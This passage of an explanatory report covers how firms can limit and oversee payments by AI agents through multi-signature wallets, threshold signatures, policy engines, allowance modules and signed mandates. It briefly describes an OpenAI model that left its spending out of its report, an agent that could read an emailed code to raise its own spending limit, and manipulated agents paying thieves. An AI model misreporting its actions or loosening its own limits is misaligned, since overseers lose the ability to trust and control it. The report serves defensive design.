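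The calculation also covers only compromised keys, but an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to steal a human key if a human will approve a bad proposal. If the attacker has the same 10% chance of controlling the agent, and the bookkeeper approves one bad proposal in ten, the chance of a loss by this route is 1%, almost five times the 0.21% calculated for compromised keys. For a small firm with sensible key storage, the quality of the review probably matters more than the number of keys.

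### Removing the agent

A thief with only the agent's key cannot pay from a shared wallet, so the firm has some time to revoke the key. Revoking it takes a transaction that needs as many signatures as a payment and waits in the same queue. In the 2-of-3 wallet, the owner and the bookkeeper must both sign. In a 2-of-2 wallet, the agent would have to sign its own removal, though the firm could sign for it with a copy of the key.

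Safe's *removeOwner* documents a command that both removes a key and sets a new signature threshold. The sample code sets the threshold to one. If the firm copied that line, either person could then pay alone. Old proposals could also become valid, because the program applies the threshold in force when somebody submits a payment. A payment that the bookkeeper had signed and the owner had refused would have enough signatures to go through once it was next in the wallet's transaction order. Keeping the threshold at two avoids this but leaves a 2-of-2 wallet, which one lost key would freeze.

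The firm can avoid both problems by replacing the key instead of removing it. Safe's *swapOwner* describes a command that replaces an old key with a new one in a single transaction and has no setting for the threshold. The new key could belong to the agent or to a third person. Either way, the old key's signatures on waiting proposals stop counting, because the program checks signers against the current list.

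Fraudsters can also exploit the process for replacing a signer, for example by posing as a bookkeeper who has lost a phone. engn33r and colleagues recommend confirming any change of signer through several independent channels, such as a video call and a signed message.

Changing the list of signers takes the same number of signatures as buying a $40 dataset. In the 2-of-3 wallet, a manipulated agent and one inattentive person are therefore enough to add an attacker's key or lower the threshold to one, so the firm could lose its whole balance through a single mistaken approval. Candide, which makes wallet software, offers a tool that shows signers in plain words what a transaction would change, such as reducing the threshold from 2-of-3 to 1-of-3, before they sign.

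### Payments that bypass the signatures

Key holders can also attach a module to a Safe account. A module is a separate program that can make payments from the wallet under its own rules. Attaching one requires a transaction with enough signatures to meet the threshold, but the module can then pay without their signatures. Safe's *Modules* lists uses such as recurring payments, spending allowances and the recovery of lost access, and warns that a malicious module can fully compromise the wallet.

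If any module lets the agent's key spend alone, the wallet effectively requires only one signature for payments that module permits, even though the wallet's app still displays "2 out of 3".

Thieves used this route on 16 November 2026 to take $6.45 million, mostly in USDC, from one Safe account. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026), which uses the wallet's former name, cites a blockchain analyst who found that the attacker did not break the multi-signature program. The wallet had a module called Zodiac Roles, which lets key holders authorize a chosen address or bot to act with a single signature. The analyst suspected that someone had compromised the module or set its permissions wrongly. A firm might well use such a module to let an agent trade or pay bills, so an agent's wallet could be drained in a similar way, although CoinGape does not report that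 an AI agent was involved in this case.

A module's own code can also be faulty. In May 2026 an attacker took about $3.2 million from 86 Safe accounts in two hours through the SquidRouterModule, written by another developer. Halborn, a blockchain security company, explains that the module accepted a message as safe if it contained a fixed string of text. That string was in the module's published code, so anyone could copy it. Stricter signature thresholds would not have protected the accounts.

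Safe also supports guards, programs that check a transaction before and after it executes and can block it. A guard on payments that key holders sign does not automatically cover payments by modules. George and Meissner's code has a separate type of guard for module payments, so a firm that relies on a guard to refuse unknown recipients needs to install both types.

Owners should check a shared wallet for modules before they put any money in. In Safe's sample code, the agent's software creates the wallet and adds the two humans to it. The setup command can also attach modules, so a compromised agent could create a wallet that appears to require two of three signatures but has a module that can move money without them. The modules, key holders and threshold are all recorded on the blockchain, and checking them takes a few minutes.

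### Does co-signing defeat the purpose of an agent?

Approving all 400 of the research firm's daily data requests would take someone over an hour, even at ten seconds each. The agent would also have to wait for each approval, and Safe warns that collecting approvals in a shared wallet can take minutes or hours. If each wait were five minutes, and the agent needed each answer before making its next request, one day's work would take more than 33 hours. Mouallem and Eyal call it unacceptable to wait for a user to receive a message when processing a small payment.

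Safe's *Basic setup to equip your AI agent with a Smart Account* discourages making the agent the only signer, but says that many projects do it anyway for simplicity.

The objection is right about two-cent requests but weak against co-signing the $3,000 licence, because the firm knows the renewal date in advance and a wait of several hours does no harm. The $40 datasets are in between. Approving a few a month is not much work, but an agent that needs one at midnight may have to stop until morning.

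engn33r and colleagues want at least three signers and a threshold of half or more, but they make an exception for frequent operations that a program constrains tightly. The research firm could apply the same idea by keeping most of its money in the 2-of-3 wallet and giving the agent a second wallet that it controls alone. Each Monday the owner or the bookkeeper would approve a $40 transfer to the agent's wallet, enough for five days of data requests. That one approval would replace 2,000 separate approvals, and the small balance would limit the loss if the agent went wrong. An allowance module can achieve much the same result with a single wallet, if the firm is willing to trust the module's code.

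## Where else can approvals and limits be enforced?

A Safe account checks signatures when somebody submits the payment to the blockchain. The research firm could apply its rules earlier, when the payment is signed, by splitting one key so that nobody can sign alone or by leaving the key with a service that signs only what a policy allows. It could also use a contract that tracks how much the agent has spent.

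### One signature from two shares of a key

With a threshold signature, several parties hold shares of one private key and jointly produce one ordinary signature without putting the key together. Schnorr signatures are the easiest to split this way because their formula is mostly addition.

A single signer has a private key x and picks a new random number r, called a nonce, for each payment. (A Safe account's nonce is a sequence number, which is something else.) The public counterparts are X = x·G and R = r·G, where G is a fixed point on a curve, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from X to x. Hashing R, X and the payment message gives a number e. The signature consists of R and

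s = r + e·x.

Anyone can check it by confirming that s·G = R + e·X.

Suppose the firm's server holds a share x₁ and the owner's phone holds x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = x. Each picks its own nonce and computes a partial value from its own numbers. The partial values add up to a complete signature:

(r₁ + e·x₁) + (r₂ + e·x₂) = (r₁ + r₂) + e·(x₁ + x₂) = r + e·x.

This toy case uses e = 5 and arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Real systems use a prime with dozens of digits.

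| | Server | Phone | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key share x | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Nonce r | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Partial value r + 5x | 107, or 6 | 180, or 79 | 85 |

A single signer with key 53 and nonce 22 would get 22 + 5 × 53 = 287, which is also 85 modulo 101. *Improving security for users of decentralized exchanges through multiparty computation* (2021) notes that nobody can distinguish the joint signature from one made by a single key holder. The blockchain can therefore check it in the usual way, without a special contract.

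### What a secure protocol adds

The toy version is unsafe if either party is dishonest or careless with nonces. If the server reuses the nonce 7 for a second payment with e = 8, its partial value is 7 + 8 × 20 = 167, which is 66 modulo 101. The two partial values differ by 60 and the two values of e differ by 3, so dividing 60 by 3 gives the server's secret share, 20.

Single signers often avoid accidentally reusing a nonce by computing it from the key and the message. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues warn in *RFC 9591* that this can expose the key when several parties sign together. A dishonest phone could ask to sign the same message twice and change its own nonce the second time, which would change e but leave the server's nonce the same.

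Their document specifies FROST, a protocol with two rounds. In the first, each signer picks two nonces, d and b, and sends out their public counterparts. In the second, each signer receives the message and everyone's counterparts, and returns

sᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·bᵢ + λᵢ·e·xᵢ.

The factor ρᵢ is a hash that covers the message and all the counterparts, so a partial value made for one payment can't be used for another. This blocks forgeries that were possible in earlier designs. Signers must delete their nonces after use. A signer who sends a bad partial value can still prevent a valid signature, but the other signers can identify who sent it.

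The weight λᵢ lets any m of n holders sign, through a method called Shamir secret sharing. For 2-of-3, software makes the key the value of a straight line at 0 and gives each holder the value at another point. If the key is 53 and the slope is 10, the agent's server gets the value at 1, which is 63, the owner gets 73 and the bookkeeper gets 83. Any two shares determine the line, while a single share is consistent with every possible key. The server and the owner use the weights 2 and −1, which give 2 × 63 − 73 = 53, and the server and the bookkeeper use 3/2 and −1/2, which also give 53. The signers apply the weights inside their partial values, so nobody has to reveal a share. For a higher signature threshold, the software replaces the line with a curve that m points determine.

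Ordinary Ethereum and Base accounts use another kind of signature, ECDSA, which is harder to split. Its formula is s = (h + t·x)/r, where h is a hash of the message and t is a public number derived from R. The parties must divide by the nonce r without any of them learning all of it, because anyone who knows r and s can solve for the private key x. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) explains that the parties have to split both the key and the nonce among themselves, and that the proofs used to detect cheating can add a lot of complexity. NIST, the American standards institute, is still collecting proposals for threshold schemes and hosted 24 preview talks on them in September and October 2026.

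### What the research firm would gain and lose

A 2-of-3 key would require as many signers as the firm's Safe account, but each payment would cost only the fee for an ordinary transfer. Outsiders could not see how many people must approve a payment, and an auditor could see who approved one only from the signers' own logs.

Removing a signer is also less certain with a split key. The remaining holders can create new shares of the same key, but the old shares still work with each other. If a dismissed bookkeeper kept an old share and someone else failed to delete theirs, those two shares could still produce a valid signature. A Safe account stops counting a removed key at once. To be as certain with a split key, the firm would have to move its money to a new key.

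The signing mathematics also doesn't check the payment amount. If two holders in a 2-of-3 scheme run software that signs whatever it receives, they will approve a $3,000 payment just as they would a two-cent one.

Circle's wallets for agents require two key shares to sign each payment, but not two approvals. Splitting the key prevents anyone at Circle from moving the money without the user's authorization. The agent never gets a share, but once the user has logged in with an emailed code, it can make payments through Circle's command-line program without a person approving each one. Circle limits what the agent can spend by applying a spending policy to each request.

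Alqithami describes a policy service that holds a key share and takes part in signing only when a transaction meets its rules, which amounts to "a cryptographic veto".

### A signer that checks each request

A policy engine can also control the whole key. Fireblocks, which safeguards cryptocurrency for companies, gives an agent credentials for requesting signatures but no private key. Its payment agent has no spending cap in its code, so without a policy it would pay whatever price a seller quoted, up to the wallet's balance. Fireblocks enforces the policy's limits in its own systems, so they still apply if someone takes over the agent's server.

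Cobo's *Policy engine* describes how the service checks a request. Suppose the research firm allows USDC transfers to five listed sellers, with an approval threshold of $200, and the agent asks to pay one of those sellers $40 for a dataset. The engine first checks whether the agent may make transfers at all. It then applies the rules on recipients, tokens and amounts. Finally, it checks whether the payment would take the agent's recent spending over a limit. The $40 payment passes all three checks, so the service signs it.

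If a fraudster has persuaded the agent to use an unlisted address, the second check blocks the payment and the agent receives an error code and a reason. If the agent instead asks to pay the $3,000 licence fee to a listed seller, the engine holds the payment and notifies the owner. The agent gets a reference number for checking the decision, and the payment goes ahead automatically once the owner approves it.

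Approval does not cancel the other limits. In Cobo's system, an operation must pass all of them, so a daily limit of $1,000 would block the licence fee even if the owner approved it. When an agent hits a limit, the refusal includes the current total and the time when more of the limit will become available. This helps the agent plan, but an attacker who controls the agent can use it to request exactly what is left.

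#### Ways around a policy engine

These services have some surprising exceptions. Cobo, for example, skips dollar limits and lets the operation proceed if it has no current price for the token. A dollar limit might therefore not have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending away its little-traded token. Cobo also accepts limits in units of the token, which need no price.

Circle limits spending from an agent's wallet to $100 of USDC a month unless the owner sets a different limit. To change a spending policy, the owner enters a code that Circle sends by email. An agent that manages its owner's inbox might be able to read the code and raise its own limit, so the owner should use an email address the agent cannot access. Circle's program can also operate wallets imported from a private key, but Circle warns that its spending policies do not apply to them.

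Fireblocks recommends requiring two approvers for any policy change. Otherwise, someone who steals one administrator's password could remove the limits on every agent in a company.

The firm also has to trust the provider. A provider that controls the whole key could ignore its own policy, and so could a thief inside the company. Splitting the key, as Circle does, prevents the provider from paying alone, but the provider can still fail to apply a limit or refuse to sign a legitimate payment.

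#### Signing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave reduces the number of people the firm has to trust. It is a section of a computer that the hardware isolates, so even the machine's operator cannot read the secrets inside. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there.

MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) describes a design with two keys. The agent's software holds an agent key, which proves who is making a request, while a separate account key controls the money. The software signs a request with the agent key, and the server passes it to the enclave. The program inside the enclave verifies the request, checks the policy, and signs with the account key if the payment is allowed. It returns only the signature and a record of the decision. The program has no internet connection or permanent storage.

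The account key therefore has to be stored elsewhere, and in this design the server keeps it in a database, encrypted with the agent key. A thief who obtained both the database record and the agent key could apparently decrypt the account key and pay without going through the enclave. The design also has an export command that returns the encrypted account key for the agent's software to decrypt. The firm should disable export and encrypt the account key with a key that the agent does not hold.

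MetaMask, which was preparing its own enclave product, preferred an enclave to threshold signing because it was faster. It reported that even a fast threshold protocol took four to five seconds to sign when five computers shared the key. Signing with two shares should take less time. At five seconds each, the research firm's 400 requests would add 33 minutes of waiting to the agent's day. That delay is tolerable for background research but not for an agent that trades.

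#### What the signature leaves out

A policy engine can check many things about a purchase, but its control ends when it releases the signature. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi et al., 2026) examines which terms the blockchain then enforces. It compares 12 ways of authorizing a stablecoin payment and reports 31,800 trials on local copies of the programs in use.

The signature in a typical x402 payment fixes the payer, recipient, amount and expiry time, but not what is being bought. If a seller offers two datasets at $40 each, the blockchain cannot show which one the payment was for, so the seller has to keep its own records. The signature also doesn't fix who may submit it. Of 26,653 USDC authorizations that You and colleagues sampled on Base, 98.7% used a method that lets anyone holding the signature submit it, but the money still goes to the recipient the payer chose.

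The payer can tie the payment to a specific order by putting a hash of the order's terms in a field that normally contains a random number. Restricting who can submit the payment as well usually requires an extra contract. The version that You and colleagues built used 25% more computation than a simpler transfer that only the recipient can submit, and computation determines the network fee.

### Limits counted by a contract

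The simplest on-chain limit is a token approval. The owner tells the USDC contract that another address may withdraw up to a certain amount, and the contract subtracts each withdrawal. You et al. show that the spender can send the money to anyone and that the permission has no expiry date. Circle's policy engine also does not check withdrawals that a spender makes outside Circle's service using an existing approval.

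#### Safe's allowance module

Safe's allowance module adds a spending limit that resets automatically. In Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury*, the account's owners attach the module, register the agent's address, and set an amount and a reset time for each token. They sign once to set this up. For the research firm's daily data budget of $8, they would enter an amount of 8,000,000 units, because USDC has six decimal places, and a reset time of 1,440 minutes.

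To spend, the agent signs a transfer with its own key and submits it to the module. The module tracks how much each agent has spent of each token and sets that total back to zero if the reset time has passed. It makes the transfer only if the new payment keeps the total within the limit. A sequence number prevents anyone from reusing the agent's signature.

The sample code sets a limit of 1 USDC a day, but the text beneath it gives the limit as 10, so owners should check the units.

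Safe's *Set up and use spending limits* explains that a transfer above the remaining allowance needs the account's usual number of signatures. Only the account's signers can change the limit, and the old limit stays in force until the change goes through. The limit doesn't restrict who receives the money, so a manipulated agent could send each day's $8 allowance to a thief.

Bugs in a module's code can make it miscount spending. According to Candide's *Allowance Module v1.0.0 Migration Guide*, the previous version could count a failed transfer as money spent. The new version fixes this but allows an agent only 65,534 transfers of any one token from an account. At 400 transfers a day, the research firm would reach that limit in about 33 working weeks and then have to register a new address for the agent. The firm could avoid this by having the agent withdraw $8 once a day into its own wallet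 and pay the sellers from there.

Accounts with the old module do not update automatically. The owners have to attach the new one, set up the allowances again and detach the old one. If they forget the last step, the agent has two allowances.

#### MetaMask's delegations

MetaMask, which makes a widely used wallet, offers more varied limits for its smart accounts. The account's owner grants the agent a delegation, a permission that can have conditions attached. Separate contracts called caveat enforcers check these conditions whenever the agent uses the delegation. Any failed check cancels the whole transaction, so no money moves. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns that a delegation with no enforcers lets the agent do anything the account itself could do. An owner could grant one by forgetting to add conditions, whereas a Safe allowance always has an amount.

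MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes* describes several ways to limit spending. A fixed limit of 10 USDC lets the agent spend that much in total, in one payment or many. A periodic limit of 10 USDC a day resets daily, counting from a chosen start time. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* specifies that unused allowance doesn't carry over, so an agent that spends nothing from Monday to Thursday can still spend only 10 USDC on Friday.

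A streaming limit grows by the second. After t seconds the agent can have spent at most

min(maximum, initial amount + rate × t).

In MetaMask's example, the agent's spending limit starts at 10 USDC and rises by 0.1 USDC a second to a maximum of 100. It reaches the maximum after 15 minutes, which would give an owner little time to notice a problem. At 0.01 USDC a minute, the same increase would take more than six days.

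MetaMask's *Check the delegation state* shows developers how to read the amount left in the current period directly from the enforcer, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account of its spending.

*Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025* (Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze, 2025) reports on a two-week audit that included a new enforcer for periodic limits. The audit found no critical design flaws. One serious problem was that a token transfer could fail undetected, and MetaMask responded by adding a warning to its documentation. MetaMask fixed another serious problem, which was that a delegation covering around 100 tokens might need more computation than the blockchain allows in one block, which would have blocked the agent's payments.

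These faults would mostly have stopped an agent from spending money it was allowed to spend. The module thefts in the previous section show that mistakes in similar code can also let thieves empty an account.

### Choosing where to put the rule

The agent's prompt is the weakest place to set a limit. Pash told the agent Lobstar Wilde to make no mistakes, but it still gave away its whole holding. Limits in the agent's code are firmer because the model cannot override a comparison of two numbers. But if the server running that code can also use the key directly, anyone who takes over the server can skip the comparison. Fireblocks offers optional checks of this kind, such as a list of permitted seller websites, but only in addition to its policy rules.

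Gong recommends enforcing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. On-chain rules are more visible and harder to evade, but they can be rigid and expensive, and they can expose a company's list of suppliers to competitors. A policy engine can keep that list private and use more context.

| Mechanism | Where the rule is | Who could change or ignore it | What the public can verify | Cost and speed |
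|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-signature contract | The wallet's program | Enough key holders to meet the signature threshold, or an attached module | Key holders, signature threshold and who signed | Network fee for each payment, and minutes or hours for people to sign |
| Threshold signature | The shares of the key | Enough share holders to sign | Only that the signature is valid | Ordinary network fee, and up to several seconds plus any wait for a person |
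| Policy engine | The provider's servers | The provider, or whoever can edit the policy | Only the resulting payment | Provider's charges, and usually under a second unless a person must approve |
| Secure enclave | A program in isolated hardware | Whoever can replace the program or extract the key | Which program is running, if the operator publishes attestations | Cost of running the server, and nearly as fast as signing with one key |
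| Allowance or delegation | A contract linked to the account | The account's signers, or an attacker who finds a flaw in the code | The code, the limit and the amount spent | Network fee for each transfer, and the time to confirm it |
| Agent's prompt or code | The agent's own software | The model, or anyone who manipulates it or controls its server | Nothing | Almost free and immediate |

The research firm could combine two of these by replacing the weekly $40 transfer to the agent with an allowance of the same size and having a policy engine control the key that spends it. The allowance would cap the loss if the provider failed to apply its policy. The engine would restrict payments to approved sellers, which the allowance module cannot do. For $40 a week, the firm may not want to maintain both, and the allowance alone would keep a month's loss below $200 even if nobody noticed a problem.

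## What must a co-signer see, and through which channel?

Limits on unattended spending leave people to approve the larger payments. When the research firm's agent proposes the $3,000 licence renewal, the bookkeeper's signature will be valid whether or not they understood the payment. But they will have consented only to what they could see and follow.

### The terms an approval must fix

A usable approval fixes the seven terms below. If the bookkeeper types "yes, go ahead" in a chat with the agent, the reply doesn't specify which account pays or how much, and the agent could apply it to a different payment an hour later. The last two columns show which terms a signature covers in a Safe account and in a typical x402 payment.

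| Term | What could happen if the approval left it open | Safe signature | x402 signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | The money comes from the wrong account | Covered | Covered |
| Recipient | A thief redirects the payment | Covered | Covered |
| Asset | The wallet sends 3,000 of some other token | Covered | Covered |
| Amount | The seller collects more than the agreed price | Covered | Covered |
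| Purpose | The right seller supplies the wrong licence | Not covered | Not usually covered |
| Expiry | Somebody uses the approval months later | Not covered | Covered |
| Single use | The seller collects twice | Covered | Covered |

Changing a covered term voids the signature, so the agent has to ask again. Other terms can change without voiding it. After the bookkeeper signs, the agent could order a different $3,000 licence from the same seller, and the signature would still be valid. The firm should therefore store the order with the approval, or put a hash of the order in the payment, as You and colleagues describe. A policy engine should likewise cancel any earlier approvals if the agent edits a request that is still pending.

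### Why the raw data is unreadable

These are the instructions for paying the licence seller $3,000 in USDC, with an invented address:

```
a9059cbb
0000000000000000000000007c1f4b0e93d25a68c0b7e4419fd83a5526be90d1
00000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000b2d05e00
```

The first line stands for "transfer". The second is the seller's address, with zeros in front. The third is the amount in base 16, counted in millionths of a dollar, so b2d05e00 means $3,000. If that line ended in 6fc23ac00 instead, the payment would be $30,000. The currency doesn't appear because it depends on which program receives the instructions.

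Blind signing means approving a transaction without being able to see what it will do. Bruikman (2026) observes in *Clear Signing* that many large cryptocurrency thefts end with a user confirming something they cannot meaningfully understand, even when the attack began with phishing or a break-in.

Decoding software can turn the three lines into "transfer 3,000 USDC" and the seller's address. The software has to identify the receiving program correctly, since any program can have an instruction called "transfer" that does something else. The bookkeeper also has to compare the address with one the seller supplied earlier, not one the agent has just provided.

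A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and lists the results. It can reveal effects that a short description omits, such as a change to the wallet's signers. But whoever supplies the copy could supply a false one. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* proposes asking several independent computers for a fingerprint of the current state and rejecting the simulation if even one returns a different one. Even an accurate simulation only describes the moment it was run, and a program may behave differently by the time the payment executes.

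The third check uses the transaction's hash. A hardware wallet, a device that stores a key and has its own screen, can display the hash it is about to sign. The Security Alliance, a group that publishes security guidance for cryptocurrency users, tells signers to recompute the hash from the payment details with an independent tool and confirm that it matches the one on the device. The hashes will differ if the wallet's website has sent the device a different transaction. The group also wants every signer to check the data on at least two devices and through two communication channels, and at least two signers to simulate the transaction.

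If the hashes match, the bookkeeper knows that the device will sign the details entered in the tool, but those details could still be wrong. If the agent took the address from a fake invoice and the bookkeeper copied it into the tool, the hashes would match and the money would go to the fraudster.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after its authorized signers approved the transaction that made the theft possible. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The money was in a Safe multi-signature wallet, and according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), three of the six signers gave valid signatures.

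The signers were using Safe's website, which the attackers had altered after compromising a Safe developer's computer. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the site worked normally except when Bybit was about to make a transaction from this wallet. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer. The transaction they actually signed gave control of the wallet to the attackers, who emptied it within 13 blocks, about two and a half minutes.

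The wallet's program followed its rules. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stated that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts, and Bybit reported that its forensic experts had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. The signers held separate keys but all viewed the payment through the same altered website, which made that view a single point of failure in the terms of the earlier theft calculations. A higher signature threshold would probably not have helped, because the additional signers would have looked at the same website.

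It is less clear what the signers saw on their hardware wallets. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the genuine and altered requests and found visible differences, but the important part was unreadable in both. Some devices would have shown the separate fields, while others would have required blind signing. Bybit had approved a similar-looking request in January, so even a signer who noticed the unusual format might have accepted it. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and did not check the data carefully. But the researchers also expect people to sign blindly and want designers to plan for it.

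Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking the transaction on a separate secure computer and comparing the full hashes. Rivas and colleagues add two measures that depend less on the signers being careful. A simpler wallet program, limited to the transfers Bybit needed, could have shown each request in readable form. A service that compared transactions with preset policies might have stopped the Bybit transaction regardless of what the signers believed. The research firm could use both ideas, since its agent only needs to send USDC to a few sellers.

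### What wallet makers have changed

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials within a week of the theft. It also began rejecting proposals whose signature does not match the transaction, which Rivas and colleagues confirmed by testing. The wallet now has a feature called Safe Shield, which, according to Safe, simulates transactions, flags first-time recipients and unverified programs, and rates the severity of each finding. If it warned that the licence seller's address was new, the bookkeeper would have a good reason to telephone the seller.

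However, Safe Shield displays its results in the wallet's interface, so an attacker who altered that interface could presumably hide the warnings. Safe's *Continuous enterprise wallet security protection at every step* also describes a system called Safenet that enforces checks on the blockchain, where changing a web page would not switch them off.

Other companies have worked on making transactions readable. Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, started a project called Clear Signing in 2023 and in May 2026 handed it over to the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development. Bruikman explains that developers describe what their programs' instructions do in a shared format, ERC-7730, and put the descriptions in a registry. Independent reviewers can attest that a description is accurate, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Contributors include MetaMask, Trezor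 and Fireblocks. In an example from EtherWorld's *Ethereum Introduces Clear Signing for Safer Crypto Transactions*, the signer reads "Swap 1,000 USDC for 0.05 ETH on Uniswap" instead of raw data.

Ledger says that the signing device verifies the description, and that adding a description never alters the transaction. The device's check would help even if an attacker had changed the website. The remaining risk is that anyone can contribute a wrong description, which would mislead users of every wallet that trusted it. Programs without a description remain as unreadable as before.

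The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing a Trillion Dollar Security grant for WEBCAT* (2026) describes a grant for another project, WEBCAT, which compares a website's code with a list its developers have signed. An early version for Firefox blocks the page if the two differ, and the grant will pay for a version that wallets can build in. WEBCAT protects only sites that enrol, and it might also fail against an attacker who has taken over a developer's computer, as in the Bybit case, if that computer can sign a new list.

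### Signed mandates

These tools make a blockchain payment easier to understand, but they don't record what the buyer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records this in signed statements called mandates, for card payments as well as stablecoins. Google released the current version, 0.2, on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment standard.

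AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate shows the seller what the buyer has agreed to buy. The payment mandate authorizes the charge and goes to the payment credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Both contain a hash of the final order that the seller signed. If the seller changes the price or the item afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

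When the buyer is present, the agent assembles the order and passes both mandates to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the buyer the terms and collects a signature. AP2 forbids using a language model to run this screen. The research firm's owner could renew the $3,000 licence this way.

When the owner is absent, the agent works within limits the owner has already signed. Suppose the owner signs "open" mandates to buy one dataset on pet-food sales for up to $50 before Friday, in effect setting a $50 approval threshold for that purchase. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's private key. When the agent finds a suitable dataset for $40, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact order and sends them with the open ones. The seller checks the order against the owner's limits and the credential company checks the payment,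 both with ordinary code.

AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt has failed, but the protocol also treats the agent as a possible attacker, and an attacker would ignore this rule. Two sellers would not see each other's orders, so the credential company is best placed to notice that an agent has used the same mandate twice.

The agent also drafts the limits that the owner signs. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* found that a model working from a summary often wrote permissions that allowed payments to an attacker's account, so the owner has to read the limits on the trusted surface as carefully as a final order. AP2 also lets verifiers accept an approved agent provider's signature in place of the buyer's. The mandate then shows that the provider vouched for the buyer's consent, which is weaker evidence than the buyer's own signature.

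After the purchase, the seller and the processor return signed receipts. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the mandates as a durable record of consent. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) recommends a similar record for any consequential action by an agent, linking the person and the agent to the request, the authorization and the policy version in force. It also recommends keeping this record separate from the agent's own account of what it did. The OpenAI model that left its spending out of its report is a good reason to keep the two separate.

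Merchants, banks and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer has authorized an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for them to see it.

### A channel the agent cannot use

A clear display is of little use if the agent can answer for the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper approves payments by email and the agent has access to the mailbox, the agent, or anyone who has taken control of it, can write the reply. A shared chat account or a browser where the bookkeeper is already logged in creates the same problem. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge et al., 2026) found approval steps unreliable where the agent can reach the channel.

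The description of the payment must be independent of the agent too. A separate phone doesn't help much if it displays a summary that the agent wrote. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a design for agent payments, has the signing software read the recipient and amount from the data it will sign and ignore what the agent declares. If the software cannot interpret the data, it sends the request to a person, which is sensible only if that person has another way to read the data. Otherwise, refusing the request would be safer.

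Circle emails the owner a code to approve a policy change, which protects the limits only if the agent cannot read the owner's mailbox. The code goes to the same address the owner uses to log in to the agent's wallet, so the security of both depends on one mailbox. Even if the mailbox is private, an owner who pastes the code into a session the agent controls has to trust the agent to use it for the change it described.

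According to The Paypers, Coinbase's trading agents work under limits enforced on Coinbase's servers, which the owner changes in the Coinbase app or website after logging in with a password and a second factor. The agent can show the owner where the settings are but cannot change them. One limit halts trading if the portfolio falls by a chosen percentage, and only the owner can restart trading. An agent that operates the owner's browser might still reach the settings page if the owner is logged in there, so the phone app is the safer place to make changes.

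Fireblocks sends requests for approval to an app on the approver's phone, and its policy system will not sign the payment without that approval.

For a company, Fireblocks's arrangement is the strongest of the three because the approver uses a different device and approves individual payments as well as changes to limits. It still depends on the phone, and Wang concedes that none of the design's guarantees hold if an attacker controls the owner's phone. The bookkeeper should not install the agent on the phone that approves its payments or let the agent control that phone remotely.

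### Changing the rules

Raising a limit needs stronger approval than making a payment, because it authorizes later payments that nobody will review. Wrongly approving a $40 dataset loses the firm $40, while wrongly raising the agent's weekly allowance from $40 to $4,000 could lose it $16,000 in four weeks. The request to raise the allowance may also look less serious, since no money moves when the owner approves it.

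Wang's design ranks changes by risk. Increasing a budget, widening what an agent may do or clearing the list of permitted recipients requires a fingerprint or face scan on the owner's phone. Adding one recipient, removing a restriction on operating hours or extending an expiry date requires only an ordinary confirmation. That seems too lenient for new recipients. If the address belongs to a thief, a manipulated agent can send its whole existing budget there without breaking any limit.

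A fingerprint confirms who approved a change, but the owner may still have misunderstood it. Fireblocks advises requiring two approvers for every policy change, which gives a second person the chance to object. The research firm's 2-of-3 Safe account has no separate rule for changing the signers. The owner and the bookkeeper could agree to both sign any such change, but the wallet would enforce this only if they installed a custom guard.

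One person alone should be able to lower a limit or stop the agent immediately. In Wang's design, the owner can freeze an agent at any time, and the software then signs nothing more for it. Payments already signed can still go through, and so can withdrawals under earlier allowances, which the owner has to revoke separately on the blockchain.

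## How reliably do reviewers catch a bad payment?

A bookkeeper who signs everything gives no protection against a manipulated agent, even if the display is clear. Protection depends on the detection rate, d, the share of bad payments that a reviewer refuses. A bad payment is one the owner would refuse if they knew the facts, such as a transfer to a thief or a second purchase of the same dataset. If the research firm's agent proposes ten bad payments and the bookkeeper refuses eight, d is 80% and the miss rate, 1 − d, is 20%.

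The earlier estimate of a 1% chance of loss through a bad proposal assumed that there is a 10% chance an attacker controls the agent and that the bookkeeper catches 90% of bad payments. If the bookkeeper catches only half, the chance of loss is 5%. The detection rate also affects where to set the approval threshold, because a review that misses most bad payments isn't worth much time.

### Why approval rates don't settle it

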